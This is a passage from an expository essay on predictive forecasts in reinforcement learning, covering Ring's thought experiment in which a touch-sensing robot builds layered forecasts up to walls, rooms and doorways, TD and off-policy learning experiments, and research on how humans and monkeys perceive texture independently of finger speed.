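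Either c or z may be zero. To forecast whether a basketball shot will go in, Ring sets c to 0 throughout and z to 1 if the ball passes through the net. To forecast the number of steps to a wall, he sets c to 1 for each forward step and z to 0. A one-step prediction is also a forecast. Its option takes a single action and then stops, with c = 0 and z equal to the sensor reading. The nexting predictions are forecasts too, because a discount of γ has the same effect as stopping with probability 1 − γ after each step, with z = 0.

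Suppose a robot is n steps from a wall and counts its forward steps, so that c = 1 and z = 0. It always takes the first step. The option stops at the wall, and after each step that does not reach the wall, it continues with probability 0.9. The robot is therefore sure of collecting 1, and with probability 0.9 it also collects whatever it would expect from one step nearer:

f(n) = 1 + 0.9 f(n − 1), with f(0) = 0

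| Steps to the wall, n | Forecast, f(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 8.78 |
| 40 | 9.85 |

The forecast can never exceed 10, because even in an endless corridor the option lasts only 10 steps on average. It rises with the distance to the wall, but not in proportion. Moving the wall from 1 step away to 2 adds 0.9, while moving it from 20 to 21 adds about 0.12. An engineer could calculate the number of steps from an exact forecast, but a learned forecast is never exact. A forecast within 0.1 of the true value locates a wall 2 steps away to within about an eighth of a step, but a forecast of 9.85 with the same margin of error fits a wall anywhere from 35 to 51 steps away.

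If the option never stopped early, f(n) would equal n. It would still count steps rather than metres, so a robot whose wheels slipped on a polished floor would have a higher forecast for the same corridor. Ring warns that reinterpreting such a forecast as an objective distance is risky.

The ceiling also depends on when the option can stop. Under Ring's recursive formula, as printed, the option can stop in the starting state, before the robot has moved. With the same numbers, f(n) would then be 0.9 (1 + f(n − 1)), with a ceiling of 9. The example here follows Sutton and colleagues, whose options can stop only on arriving in a new state.

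### Learning from the next estimate

The robot could learn f(n) by following the option to its end many times and averaging the totals. *Temporal-difference learning* is a method that does not wait for the end. It corrects an estimate after every step, as follows:

1. The robot notes its estimate for the state it is in.
2. It takes a step, collects c, and observes the new state.
3. It calculates a target, which is c, plus the probability of continuing times its estimate for the new state, plus the probability of stopping times z.
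4. It moves the old estimate towards the target by a fraction equal to the step size.

Suppose the wall example has a separate estimate for each distance, all starting at 0, and a step size of 0.5. On the first walk from three steps away, every target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the estimates for distances 3, 2 and 1 all rise to 0.5. On the second walk, the target at distances 3 and 2 is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, so both estimates rise to 0.975. The target at distance 1 is still 1, so its estimate rises to 0.75. Over many walks, the estimates for distances 3, 2 and 1 approach 2.71, 1.9 and 1. The estimate for distance 1 settles first because its target doesn't depend on another estimate, and the others then settle in order of distance.

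The robot never has to stop early during these walks, because the chance of stopping affects only the target. It can keep moving while it learns about an option that would often have ended. Sutton and colleagues note that one can similarly predict when a race will reach its halfway point, even though nobody stops there.

A real robot rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it does not keep a separate estimate for each. The Critterbot had 6,065 features, 457 of which were active at any moment, and each prediction was the sum of the weights on the active features. Correcting an error changed those weights, and so also changed the predictions in other situations that shared those features. The Critterbot's version of the method also applied part of each correction to features that had been active shortly before, which slightly improved learning for the light sensor.

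### Learning about one behaviour while doing another

A robot may make a thousand forecasts about different policies, but it cannot follow all of those policies at once. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, distinguish the *target policy*, which a forecast is about, from the *behaviour policy*, which chooses the robot's commands. *Off-policy learning* means learning about a target policy from experience with a different behaviour policy.

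Learning about one policy while following another adds one operation to each update. The robot divides the probability of the chosen action under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, and multiplies the correction by the result. Suppose the robot is forecasting what would happen if it always rolled forward, but it picks among its five commands at random. When it rolls forward, the multiplier is 1 / 0.2 = 5. When it does anything else, the multiplier is 0 and the forecast doesn't change. If the robot had to wait for complete runs, it could learn from a five-step walk only after choosing forward five times in a row, which happens on average once in 3,125 attempts. With temporal-difference learning, it can learn from every forward step, because it uses its estimate for the next state in place of the outcome of the rest of the walk.

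Sutton and colleagues tested this with eight demons, each learning a policy to maximise a different sensor's reading. For 100,000 steps, the Critterbot spun left, spun right or stopped at random. All eight demons learned nearly optimal policies, such as turning to the angle where a particular infrared sensor gave its highest reading. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so eight in parallel took only about four times as long as one. In another experiment, a demon used data from about eight and a half hours of random wandering to learn how to turn and drive straight to a light.

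White and colleagues later had the robot learn 795 predictions, covering what each of its 53 sensors would do, at three time scales, under each of five constant actions. The robot moved at random for 7.3 hours. Every few seconds, on average, it suspended learning and followed one of the five actions for five seconds, so that they could compare its predictions with what happened. They divided each squared error by the variance of the quantity being predicted, so that always guessing the average would score 1. The final mean score was below 1. They take this to mean that the predictions explain a substantial portion of the variance, but a score below 1 shows only that they explain some of it. However, the mean was raised by predictions about signals that never varied, which counted as 1 however good they were.

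They then had the robot learn about a thousand policies in real time. That many policies left no time for tests, so they relied on an internal measure of error. Under common assumptions, this measure goes to zero even if the features are too poor for an accurate prediction. RUPEE had the same weakness in Minecraft.

In off-policy learning, the weights in ordinary temporal-difference learning may also grow instead of settling when many situations share features. White and colleagues used a variant that avoids this by learning a second set of weights. Its designers have proved that it converges, but some of White and colleagues' earlier runs diverged when the step sizes were badly chosen.

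Long forecasts are also difficult because errors accumulate. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn the long-run value of actions from recorded data. They point out that small errors in single steps add up, so early states can have badly wrong values even when the temporal-difference error is small. In the wall example, suppose each estimate is 0.1 higher than its target. If the option never stopped early, the forecast for a wall 40 steps away would be 44 instead of 40. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the total error can't exceed 1. Early stopping therefore limits the error, though it also makes the forecasts for distant walls harder to tell apart.

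A target that covers several recorded steps relies on fewer successive estimates, but the recorded actions may be worse than those the agent is trying to learn about. Xu and colleagues extend the target through a recorded action only if the agent estimates that the action is at least as good as the best of several sampled alternatives. Their method outperformed earlier ones on long-horizon tasks.

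### Building forecasts on forecasts

Ring combines forecasts in three ways, and he says that combining them brings abstraction into the representation. One way is to use a forecast as an *input* to other forecasts. Since the robot's current forecasts are part of its estimate of its state, each can help to calculate the others at the next step. The robot with one wall does much the same whenever it turns, since it can calculate its new list of answers only from the old one.

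A forecast can also predict another forecast, which then takes the place of c or z. Let f be the forecast of steps to the wall ahead, as in the table. A new forecast with the option "turn 90 degrees left", c = 0 and z = f predicts the value of f after the turn. If the wall on the left is four steps away, the new forecast is 3.44, which gives the robot a measure of the distance to that wall before it turns. The new forecast is learned from another estimate and not from a sensor, so any error in f passes to it, as happened to the touch-left predictions in Minecraft.

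Finally, a forecast can be *the goal of a new option*. The demons in Horde learned policies that maximised sensor readings, and an agent can similarly learn to reach states where a forecast is high. In Ring's example, a basketball player forecasts the chance of scoring from the current spot. A new option moves the player to raise that forecast and stops once it exceeds 0.9. A further forecast, with c = 1 and z = 0, then predicts the number of steps to such a spot. No sensor marks this region of the court, and its spots are alike in what the player could do there. The further forecast refers to the same region whether it is 3 steps away or 300, so any abstraction in this forecast comes from the forecasts it builds on, not from how far ahead it looks. Ring suggests that a home robot could similarly use the places where it expects to be able to recharge as landmarks.

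## How a robot's sense of touch can yield a room layout

Ring's thought experiment builds forecasts on other forecasts until a robot with a single fingertip has features that correspond to walls, rooms and doorways. It uses 47 forecasts, 18 options (five of which are the robot's five commands) and 13 further features that the robot calculates from its forecasts. Every forecast is ultimately about the touch sensor, and the camera only provides evidence for it, much as a person can see that a wall is within reach without reaching for it.

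The robot is the one in the hallway, which turns 30 degrees at a time. It moves through a flat world of houses with rooms, doorways and some round obstacles. The walls and floor have different patterns, so the camera image shows whether the robot is right up against a wall or a step away. The finger reaches just past the edge of the robot's round base, so it touches a wall only if the base is against the wall and the robot faces it to within 10 degrees. Walls block rolling, but the robot can always turn. It needs many forward steps to cross an ordinary room.

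Ring arranges the forecasts in layers. Layer 0 consists of the raw readings and commands, and each later layer uses only earlier layers. A program called a *function approximator* learns to make the forecasts. It takes in the latest readings and the previous forecasts and outputs new values for all the forecasts. Ring assumes that this program is perfect, meaning that it will learn to compute any forecast for which its inputs contain enough information.

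### From one touch to a ring of twelve

Layer 1 has one forecast, *touch*, which predicts whether the robot would feel something if it reached out now. Its option is to extend the finger, and its termination value z is the resulting touch reading. The cumulating value c is 0 in every forecast that doesn't count steps. Ring compares *touch* to the first rung of a ladder.

Layer 2 adds *touch-left* and *touch-right*, which Kearney and colleagues' Minecraft agent learned in simplified form. The option for touch-left is one turn to the left, and z is the value of touch after the turn. In everyday terms, touch-left is the answer to "Is there something I could touch just to my left?" Ring notes that this is the robot's first piece of knowledge that it can neither observe directly nor check in a single step.

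Layer 3 extends this idea to a full circle with the *touch map*, which has twelve positions numbered like the hours on a clock, with touch itself at 12. Position 1 predicts what position 12 will be after a right turn, position 2 predicts what position 1 will be after a right turn, and so on down to position 6. Positions 7 to 11 work the same way with left turns. Position 4, for example, predicts whether the robot would feel something if it turned right four times and then reached out. Together, the positions show what is within reach in every direction. Positions 1 and 11 are the same forecasts as touch-right and touch-left, so the construction contains 45 different forecasts rather than 47.

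The positions behind the robot are hard to learn because the camera shows nothing there. Ring has the robot learn the front positions first and use them as targets for their neighbours. Next to a wall, in a spot where every direction looks different, the robot can turn in place and learn which image goes with which map. This knowledge doesn't transfer to the next spot, where the images are different. But after enough spots, the robot can learn that a right turn always moves whatever was at 12 o'clock to 11. From then on it can update the map by shifting the values, even where the view is uninformative. The robot with one wall shifted its four answers in the same way, so Ring considers the touch map not yet significantly different from a standard predictive state representation.

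If low-level knowledge consists of predictions about the observation that directly follows an action, it ends with layer 1, because checking touch-left takes a turn and then a reach. Yet Ring doesn't call touch-left or the touch map high-level either, so the touch map fits neither of his two categories. It covers the robot's surroundings in every direction, but each entry still stands for one fixed series of commands with one reading at the end.

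### Something adjacent

Layer 4 introduces the first option that the robot has to learn, *rotate to touch*. The robot may extend its finger or turn, but not roll. The option stops as soon as the touch forecast is 1, and until then it stops with probability 0.1 in each state. Because each extra step risks stopping before anything is in reach, the best policy is the shortest series of turns to a position where the robot can touch something. The forecast *touch-adjacent* predicts the value of touch when this option stops, or in everyday terms, whether anything is right next to the robot.

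Because the option can stop early, touch-adjacent can be less than 1 even if the robot knows there is a wall next to it. If the wall is one turn away, the forecast is 0.9. If the wall is directly behind the robot, six turns away, the forecast is 0.9⁶ = 0.53, since Ring's formula includes a chance of stopping in the starting position. This is a 53 per cent chance that the option does not stop before contact, though Ring's footnote calls it a "0.53%" chance that it does. In the next layer, the robot treats something as adjacent if the forecast exceeds a threshold. Ring suggests 0.5, which a wall directly behind the robot only just passes. A forecast of 0.53 could also come from a robot that is 53 per cent sure of a wall straight ahead. With a stopping probability of 0.01, which Ring also considers, a known wall behind the robot would give 0.94, much closer to the plain "yes" of the everyday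 reading.

Ring thinks most people would call touch-adjacent significantly more abstract than the raw sensors. One reason he gives is that the time needed to check it varies. Checking position 4 of the touch map always takes four turns and a reach, but checking touch-adjacent can take anything from a reach alone to six turns and a reach, depending on what the robot finds. Rafols, Koop and Sutton (2005) had already made this kind of change when they extended networks of predictions about predictions from single actions to options.

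His other reason is that touch-adjacent merges many situations into one feature. A wall on the left, a wall behind and a corner all produce different touch maps, but touch-adjacent is high for all of them. If each position on the map is either yes or no, there are 4,096 possible maps. Without early stopping, touch-adjacent would only distinguish the empty map from the other 4,095.

The merging seems to matter more than the variable time. The robot could instead always turn in a full circle, reach out at each of the twelve positions, and record whether it felt anything. This check would take 24 commands every time, but it would answer the same question as touch-adjacent. Ring nearly concedes this when he says that a collection of fixed tests of various lengths could provide the same information, and that combining their results into a single feature could fairly be called abstraction. Variable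 time is less impressive without much merging, as in the Critterbot's obstacle forecast, which also took a varying time to check but only translated one sensor's reading.

Merging can't be the whole answer, because the touch forecast also merges situations. Many different camera images mean that the finger will meet a wall, and touch has the same value for all of them. But the robot can confirm touch with the same action in every case, whereas the situations that touch-adjacent merges require different behaviour: one turn to the left, four to the right, or no turn at all. No single series of commands would end in a touch in all of them. They are alike in that the robot could bring about a touch somehow.

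This is a defensible place to end low-level knowledge, and it doesn't depend on a layer's number. One odd consequence is that touch-adjacent contains less information than the layer below it. As Ring points out, a robot with a correct touch map can already work out touch-adjacent, but doing so gives it a feature that is easier to build on. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that descriptions limited to local information are coarser than those covering more of the world, and that preferring local descriptions favours skills that work in many settings. Rotate to touch, for example, works at any wall in any house.

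### Telling a wall from a pillar

In layer 5, the robot rolls forward until touch-adjacent is high. A forecast with c = 1 counts the steps, which in everyday terms is the distance to the next obstacle ahead. Ring calls this forecast "distance to touch adjacent", but *obstacle distance* is easier to remember. He considers it clearly abstract, because nothing in the raw signals identifies obstacles, open spaces or distances.

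The same layer contains a forecast of nearness, which should rise towards 1 as the robot approaches an obstacle. As defined, it would be 1 at any distance if the robot's forecasts were accurate. Touch-adjacent is 0 in open space, so the option never stops there and always ends at the obstacle. The forecast would work if the option had a 0.1 chance of stopping at each step, as most of Ring's other options do, because its value n steps from the obstacle would then be 0.9ⁿ. No later layer uses this forecast, so the mistake has no further effect.

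Layer 6 is an *obstacle map*, built like the touch map but with distances in place of touches. It shows how far the robot could roll in each of twelve directions. Ring imagines a round obstacle disappearing while the robot faces away from it. As the robot turns, it keeps shifting the old distance around the map and corrects it only when the camera faces the empty spot. The robot therefore retains knowledge of surroundings it can't currently see, but that knowledge can be outdated.

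The obstacle map can't distinguish a wall from a pillar, since either might be three steps away. Layer 7 distinguishes them by predicting what happens when the robot rolls past. It adds four options, one of which is to roll forward along a wall on the right. The robot can begin this option only if the obstacle distance at 3 o'clock is between two limits, so that the wall is close but not in the way. It stops if this distance leaves the limits or if something is adjacent, and otherwise with probability 0.1 per step. The forecast *wall-right* predicts how many steps the robot will take before it stops. The forecast is low next to a pillar, because the robot soon passes it, and approaches 10 next to a long wall, the highest value that the stopping probability allows. The other three options are for walls on the left and for rolling backward.

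"There is a wall on my right" then means that wall-right is high. The definition goes down to the fingertip as follows:

1. Wall-right is high if I could roll forward for many steps while the obstacle distance at 3 o'clock stayed within its limits.
2. The obstacle distance at 3 o'clock is the number of steps I would roll, after three right turns, before something was adjacent.
3. Something is adjacent if I could turn to a position where touch is high.
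4. Touch is high if the sensor would give a 1 when I extended my finger.

While it rolls along the wall, the robot counts its steps and uses its current estimate of the obstacle distance to judge whether the wall continues. It doesn't perform any of the turns or reaches in this definition. Suppose the wall is two steps away on the right. To check one spot with its finger, the robot would have to turn three times, roll two steps, reach out, roll back two steps and turn three times again. That is eleven commands, and the wall might be forty steps long. So although Ring is right that the robot can verify the forecast, in practice it would mostly compare its estimates with one another and only occasionally with readings from the touch sensor.

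This is a larger change than the one from obstacle distance to obstacle map. Touch-adjacent describes the robot's situation at one spot, while wall-right describes how its predictions would stay the same along a stretch of floor. Ring observes that by this layer the informal reading differs noticeably from the formal definition.

Layer 8 predicts how long the robot will take to reach a position with a wall beside it. It uses a new feature that is 1 if any of the four wall forecasts is above a threshold. One forecast estimates the number of steps to such a position if the robot chooses its commands at random, and another if it follows the quickest route it has learned. The forecast based on random movement is cruder, but Ring points out that it is always available, even where the robot has too little information to find a good route.

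In layer 9, the robot is considered *at a wall* if touch-adjacent is high and the random-movement forecast is low. It then forecasts how many steps it would roll forward before being at a wall, again with a stopping probability of 0.1. Twelve of these forecasts form a *wall map*. Ring writes that the robot can now truly "see" its surroundings. In his diagram, the obstacle map gives a short distance in the direction of a round obstacle, and the wall map gives a much longer one.

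The longer distance is an expected count of 10, however close the obstacle and the wall behind it are. The robot can't roll through the obstacle, so it would keep pushing against it, and each blocked command would add 1 to the count until the option happened to stop. An endless corridor would give the same value, so the longer distance doesn't measure the distance to the wall. A robot that treated the wall map as a map of distances and ignored the obstacle map would try to drive through obstacles.

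### Rooms, hallways and doorways

Ring computes most of a room's features from the wall map with simple arithmetic. In the table, w(12), w(3), w(6) and w(9) are the wall distances ahead, to the right, behind and to the left. Every feature except the last belongs to layer 10.

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Left-right free space | w(3) + w(9) |
| Front-back free space | w(12) + w(6) |
| In a room | All four wall distances are below a limit |
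| Centred in a room | In a room, with w(3) ≈ w(9) and w(12) ≈ w(6) |
| Room area | Left-right free space × front-back free space |
| Middle of a hallway | Centred in a room, with little left-right and much front-back free space |
| Doorway (layer 11) | Obstacles close by at 3 and 9 o'clock, and a room a few steps ahead |

These definitions work in simple cases but fail in others. For example, a robot in the middle of a room would not count as being in a room if it were directly in line with an open door and the wall distance through the door exceeded the limit. In his text, Ring requires the robot to be centred only from left to right to be in the middle of a hallway, but his formal definition also requires it to be centred from front to back, with walls within the limit at both ends. A robot near one end of the hallway would fail this test, and a very long hallway would have no middle. The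 robot also has to face along the hallway, because a quarter turn swaps the left-right and front-back free space. Ring says that he left out details about the robot's orientation for clarity, and that they would be easy to add.

The stopping probability distorts the area too. Suppose the robot is at the centre of a square room, 10 steps from each wall. With a 0.1 chance of stopping, each calculated wall distance is about 6.5, so the free space is 13 in each direction and the area is 170 instead of 400. In a room four times as wide and long, each calculated wall distance is 9.85 and the area is 388 instead of 6,400. The second room is sixteen times as large as the first, but its calculated area is only a little more than twice as large. Ring uses the area to distinguish small rooms from large ones. The calculated areas would still put the rooms in the correct order, but the forecasts would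 have to be very accurate to separate two large rooms. With a stopping probability of 0.01, the calculated area of the larger room would be about twelve times that of the smaller.

Layer 10 also has options for going to the centre of a room, going to the middle of a hallway, and rolling forward until the robot is in a room. With the last option, layer 11 can forecast the number of steps to the next room. This is forecast 47, the last in the construction. A doorway is then a place where the robot has something touchable close by on both sides and a room shortly ahead. Ring admits that this only partly matches the ordinary notion of a doorway. For example, the end of a narrow hallway that opens into a room would count as a doorway even without a door frame.

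Ring's formal definitions end with the doorway, and he only sketches layer 12. "Kitchen" might be a feature that is 1 when a particular group of forecasts about walls and doorways have certain values, and "living room" might be the set of places from which the robot can reach the kitchen by rolling through a doorway. Floor plans would consist of expectations about which rooms lead to which, and houses would differ in their floor plans.

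Few people would call knowledge of doorways low-level, although the definition of a doorway uses only commands, stopping rules and one touch signal. High-level knowledge does not obviously begin at any particular point after layer 4. The layers add distance, then extended surfaces, then arrangements of surfaces, and a reader who doubts that touch-adjacent is high-level could reasonably say that high-level knowledge starts at any of these.

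### What Ring assumed

This construction is a thought experiment that nobody ran. Ring thought it premature to build a robot that creates its own forecasts and then look for signs of high-level knowledge in its behaviour. A simulation would have been easier, but it would still have required an efficient method for finding new forecasts, which nobody had. He therefore asked only whether forecasts could represent high-level knowledge if everything else worked. He assumed a perfect function approximator because imperfect learning would have obscured the answer, as would too little experience.

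This is a sensible way to isolate the question, but it leaves the checking to the reader. Ring chose a world simple enough for readers to validate his claims without a computer, but he gives no values for most of his thresholds. Running the example on a computer would also have exposed faults that are easy to miss on paper. The robot turns in steps of 30 degrees, but its finger works only when it faces a wall to within 10 degrees. If all the walls of a house meet at right angles and the robot starts 15 degrees away from facing one squarely, it will always be at least 15 degrees off, however often it turns. It could never touch any wall, and its forecasts would never register one. A third of starting directions have this problem. Finer turns or a wider tolerance would solve it, so it doesn't refute his claims.

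The perfect function approximator is a stronger assumption than it looks. It has no memory of its own, so the robot keeps track of what is behind it by feeding the approximator's forecasts back in as inputs on the next step. Errors in the forecasts can return the same way, and Ring acknowledges in a footnote that the program would have to be robust to this feedback. *General Value Function Networks* (2018) builds the feedback into its design, using a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its internal state back into itself) in which every element of the state is a forecast. One of its test worlds is a grid where the agent sees only the colour directly in front of it, which is white everywhere except at the walls.

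Errors may also accumulate from layer to layer. Kearney and colleagues found that a poor touch forecast spoiled the touch-left and touch-right forecasts built on it, and the doorway feature depends on ten layers. If each layer were right 95 per cent of the time, and any error made every layer above it wrong, the tenth layer would be right only about 60 per cent of the time. Real errors may do less damage, and Ring notes that even a noisy forecast can help other forecasts. But he avoids the problem by assuming that the robot gets as much experience as it needs to make each layer's estimates accurate enough for the next.

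The most serious limitation is that Ring chose all the forecasts himself. He defends choosing the touch sensor on the grounds that the function approximator gets no hint about which signal is touch. This is a good answer to the charge that the robot had inside information about its sensors. But Ring still defined the forecasts using his own knowledge that walls are long, that rooms have four sides and that a quarter turn is three turns of 30 degrees.

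A robot without such a designer would have to search for its own forecasts and options. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the space of possible options as immense and criticise earlier search methods for ignoring how the agent will use the options in planning. There has been some progress since then. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) discusses agents that generate and refine their own forecasts to support a main task, but forecasts that help with trading shares need not form layers that lead to a concept like a room. Ring's robot would also need to discover, combine and reuse skills in one system, and according to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), separate methods still largely handle these tasks.

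### A test with simpler forecasts

Schaul and Ring's *Better Generalization with Forecasts* (2013) partly answers the objection about hand-picked forecasts by using a simple procedure to generate the forecasts for a simulated agent. The agent could move forward or turn 90 degrees left, and it observed only whether there was a wall directly in front of it. One of its worlds had seven identical-looking rooms, each with two exits.

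The procedure began with two sets of situations, those with a wall ahead and those without. For each set, it created a forecast of the probability that the agent would reach the set by the best route, given a 0.1 chance of stopping at each step. It then split all situations at the median value of that forecast, which produced two new sets as targets for later forecasts. It repeated this until it had 120 forecasts, without using any definition of a room or a corridor.

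Several of the forecasts nevertheless matched recognisable parts of the seven-room world, such as a dead-end corridor, corridor crossings, and the corridors that connect rooms. In a second world, a cross-shaped corridor with a reward in one of three identical-looking arms, 80 forecasts were enough to solve the task, while 120 tests from a predictive state representation were not. The comparison puts the tests at some disadvantage, because Schaul and Ring added them in order of length. Two actions give 126 sequences of up to six steps, so none of the 120 tests was longer than six steps. In the seven-room world, the forecasts still worked well when Schaul and Ring withheld half of the situations from the data used to estimate the agent's expected reward.

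However, Schaul and Ring calculated the exact values of these forecasts from a complete model of each world, not from an agent's own experience, and they say the method would not work for a real learning agent. They also decided afterwards which of the 120 forecasts corresponded to something familiar, by looking at pictures of them. The result is good evidence that useful and recognisable features are not rare among layered forecasts, at least in small and regular worlds, but it is no evidence that an agent could learn them.

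Ring's most careful conclusion is that at least some of what intuitively seems to be high-level knowledge can be expressed purely in terms of the sensorimotor stream. This holds if "expressed" means that someone can write down forecasts whose correct values would roughly correspond to walls, rooms and doorways. His definitions have faults, but a designer could fix them with better thresholds, smaller stopping probabilities and more forecasts of the same kind. Ring also writes that forecasts can provide an agent with a rich understanding of its world. That would require the agent to find suitable forecasts and learn them accurately through many layers, and the thought experiment assumes that it can do both.

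## Surface smoothness and space as laws of changing sensation

Ring lists the smoothness of glass among his examples of high-level knowledge, but his robot could never learn it, because its fingertip outputs 1 for both glass and sandpaper. The robot would need a sensor that detects vibration. It could then distinguish the two surfaces with a single stroke of the finger, whereas it has to travel many steps to check the layout of a room.

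The smoothness of a surface appears only in how sensor readings change as a finger moves across it, not in any single reading. A finger at rest vibrates no more on sandpaper than on glass.

### A forecast of smoothness

Suppose the robot can slide its finger along a surface, and each time step lasts a tenth of a second. A sensor measures how far the skin moves up and down during the step, in hundredths of a millimetre. A smoothness forecast could then have these parts:

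- The start set contains the states in which the finger is touching a surface.
- The policy is to slide the finger at a steady speed.
- The option stops after ten steps.
- The cumulating value c is the skin's up-and-down movement during the step, and the termination value z is 0.

A low total means a smooth surface. The start set matters because a finger waved through the air would also give a total of 0, so air would count as perfectly smooth. After stroking enough surfaces, the robot could learn to make the forecast from its camera image before it moved its finger.

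The readings below are invented. They assume that the skin follows every bump exactly.

| Surface | Speed (mm/s) | c per step | Total for ten steps | Distance (cm) | Total per cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 40 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Glass | 160 | 0.8 | 8 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Fine sandpaper | 40 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Fine sandpaper | 160 | 2.4 | 24 | 16 | 1.5 |

A fast stroke over glass gives a total of 8, and a slow stroke over sandpaper gives 6, so the glass seems rougher if we compare raw totals. Each total correctly predicts how much the skin will vibrate during that particular stroke, but it depends on the stroke as much as on the surface. Dividing by the distance travelled removes the effect of speed and leaves one number for each surface.

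The robot could get the same result by changing when the option stops. If every stroke ended after 16 cm, a slow stroke over glass would take 40 steps and a fast one 10, and each would give a total of 8. Over sandpaper, either stroke would give a total of 24.

Pressure causes a similar problem. *Contact forces in roughness discrimination*, the same study of pressing and sliding, treats contact force as likely to affect both the vibration of the skin and the pattern that a surface presses into it. Suppose the vibration rose in proportion to the force. Pressing a quarter as hard would then reduce the sandpaper's corrected value from 1.5 to less than 0.4, below the value for glass at full pressure. The robot could correct for force as well, or its policy could keep the force constant. A constant force would make the forecast easier to learn, but the forecast would then describe only one way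 of touching.

Correcting for speed is harder with real skin. Delhaye, Hayward and colleagues (2012) show in *Texture-induced vibrations in the forearm during tactile exploration* that the rate at which a surface moves the skin is the slope of the surface multiplied by the speed of the finger. A slope of 0.1 at 40 mm/s and a slope of 0.025 at 160 mm/s both move the skin at 4 mm/s, so the vibration alone is not enough to tell whether the surface is steep or the finger is fast.

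Greenspon, McLellan and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of scanning speed on texture-elicited vibrations*, measured the effect with a laser. They ran eight textures across the fingertips of five people with constant force at 28 speeds, from 10 to 160 mm/s. The distance the skin was displaced hardly changed with scanning speed, but the skin moved 2 to 11 times as fast at the highest scanning speed as at the lowest, depending on the texture. It would have moved 16 times as fast if it had traced the surface exactly, but skin follows fine bumps less faithfully when they pass quickly.

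Dividing the vibration's strength by speed would therefore correct too much. If the vibration is 4 times as strong at 16 times the speed, division makes the surface seem 4 times as smooth. A robot with a fingertip like ours would have to learn the right correction from experience, and it would differ somewhat between materials.

### How constant human touch is

People seem to make this correction without noticing. Boundy-Singer, Saal and Bensmaia (2017), in *Speed invariance of tactile texture perception*, mounted strips of material on a rotating drum that ran them across a person's still fingertip. Five people rated the roughness of 15 textures at 40, 80, 120 and 160 mm/s, four times for each combination. They could not see or hear the drum, and each chose their own rating scale.

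Textures felt very slightly smoother at the lowest speed, but texture explained 99 per cent of the variance in the average roughness ratings, so speed could explain at most 1 per cent. Other people rated stickiness and hardness, and texture explained 97 and 98 per cent of the variance in those ratings. As speed increased, a texture's roughness rank rose by 0.3 on average, while the ratings varied by about 0.9 ranks anyway.

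The figure of 99 per cent depends partly on the choice of materials. The textures covered the everyday range, including fabrics and sandpaper, so speed would need a large effect to be noticeable beside the differences between them. Among fifteen kinds of silk, the same small effect of speed might have explained much more of the variance. In a further experiment, six people rated how different two textures felt. Different textures felt equally different whether or not their speeds matched, but when a texture was compared with itself, it felt slightly more different if the two speeds differed.

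Some findings conflict with this account. *Contact Force and Scanning Velocity during Active Roughness Perception* cites earlier experiments in which fine surfaces felt rougher at higher speeds. Boundy-Singer and colleagues suspect that vibration from the drum's motor exaggerated a small effect of this kind in one study. They also point out that speed affects perceived roughness far more when people explore a surface with a probe, which gives them no information about speed. We would expect this if touch normally uses such information to correct the signal.

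Not every animal with a good sense of touch has this constancy. *Reliability and stability of tactile perception in the whisker somatosensory system* reports that rats feeling textures with their whiskers mostly failed to keep their judgements constant when the experimenters changed the textures' distance and speed.

### Separating texture from speed in the brain

Lieber and Bensmaia (2020), in *Emergence of an Invariant Representation of Texture in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*, looked for the source of this constancy in macaques. They ran everyday textures across the monkeys' fingertips at several speeds. They recorded from touch fibres in the nerves and from neurons in the somatosensory cortex, the brain region that processes touch. Each doubling of speed raised the firing rate by about 29 per cent in a typical nerve fibre, but by only about 14 per cent in cortical neurons. Lieber and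 Bensmaia conclude that the cortex represents texture and speed more independently than the nerves do, and that this can account for the constancy of perceived texture.

The cortex keeps information about speed while doing this. *Feeling fooled* reports results for 49 cortical neurons, ten textures and four speeds between 60 and 120 mm/s. Texture affected the firing of 48 neurons, and speed affected 29. An animal needs both kinds of information, since it may want to know how fast an object is slipping from its grip as well as what the object is made of.

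Long, Lieber and Bensmaia (2022), in *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex*, trained a program to recognise the ten textures from the timing of the neurons' electrical pulses at one speed, then tested it at another. Its accuracy was little better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. They then multiplied the intervals between pulses by the speed, so that each pulse had a position in millimetres along the surface instead of a time. With this change, the program did nearly as well at a new speed as at the one it was trained on.

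This is essentially the correction in the table, which also replaces time with distance. However, it made recognition from firing rates worse, because those rates depend only weakly on speed and the correction was too strong. Long and colleagues also knew the drum's exact speed, whereas a brain has to estimate it. Greenspon and colleagues note that coarser textures feel as if they are moving faster. If the brain used this impression to correct for speed, texture would already have distorted its estimate.

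A method that needs no estimate of speed would avoid this difficulty. In *Speed constant material perception via touch relies on natural material statistics*, Metzger and Toscani (2026) recorded vibrations as people explored 74 material samples at different speeds. A vibration is a mixture of frequencies, and its *power spectrum* gives the strength of each. Metzger and Toscani found that for natural materials, power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/fˢ, where the exponent s depends on the material.

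If s is 2, the power at any frequency is four times the power at double that frequency. Moving the finger twice as fast doubles all the frequencies, but power still falls to a quarter with each doubling, so s is still 2. Metzger and Toscani report that s was constant across speeds and could explain people's mistakes in classifying materials as well as their correct classifications. They add that the ratio between the activity of two types of nerve fibre is enough to calculate s.

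They propose s as a plausible biological solution, but this doesn't show that the brain uses it. The exponent cannot distinguish materials whose spectra differ only in overall strength, so people probably use other information too. Skin also follows fine bumps less well at high speed, so s should change a little with speed. Still, the proposal illustrates how a stable property of a surface could come from a very simple calculation.

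### Softness and the sensorimotor theory

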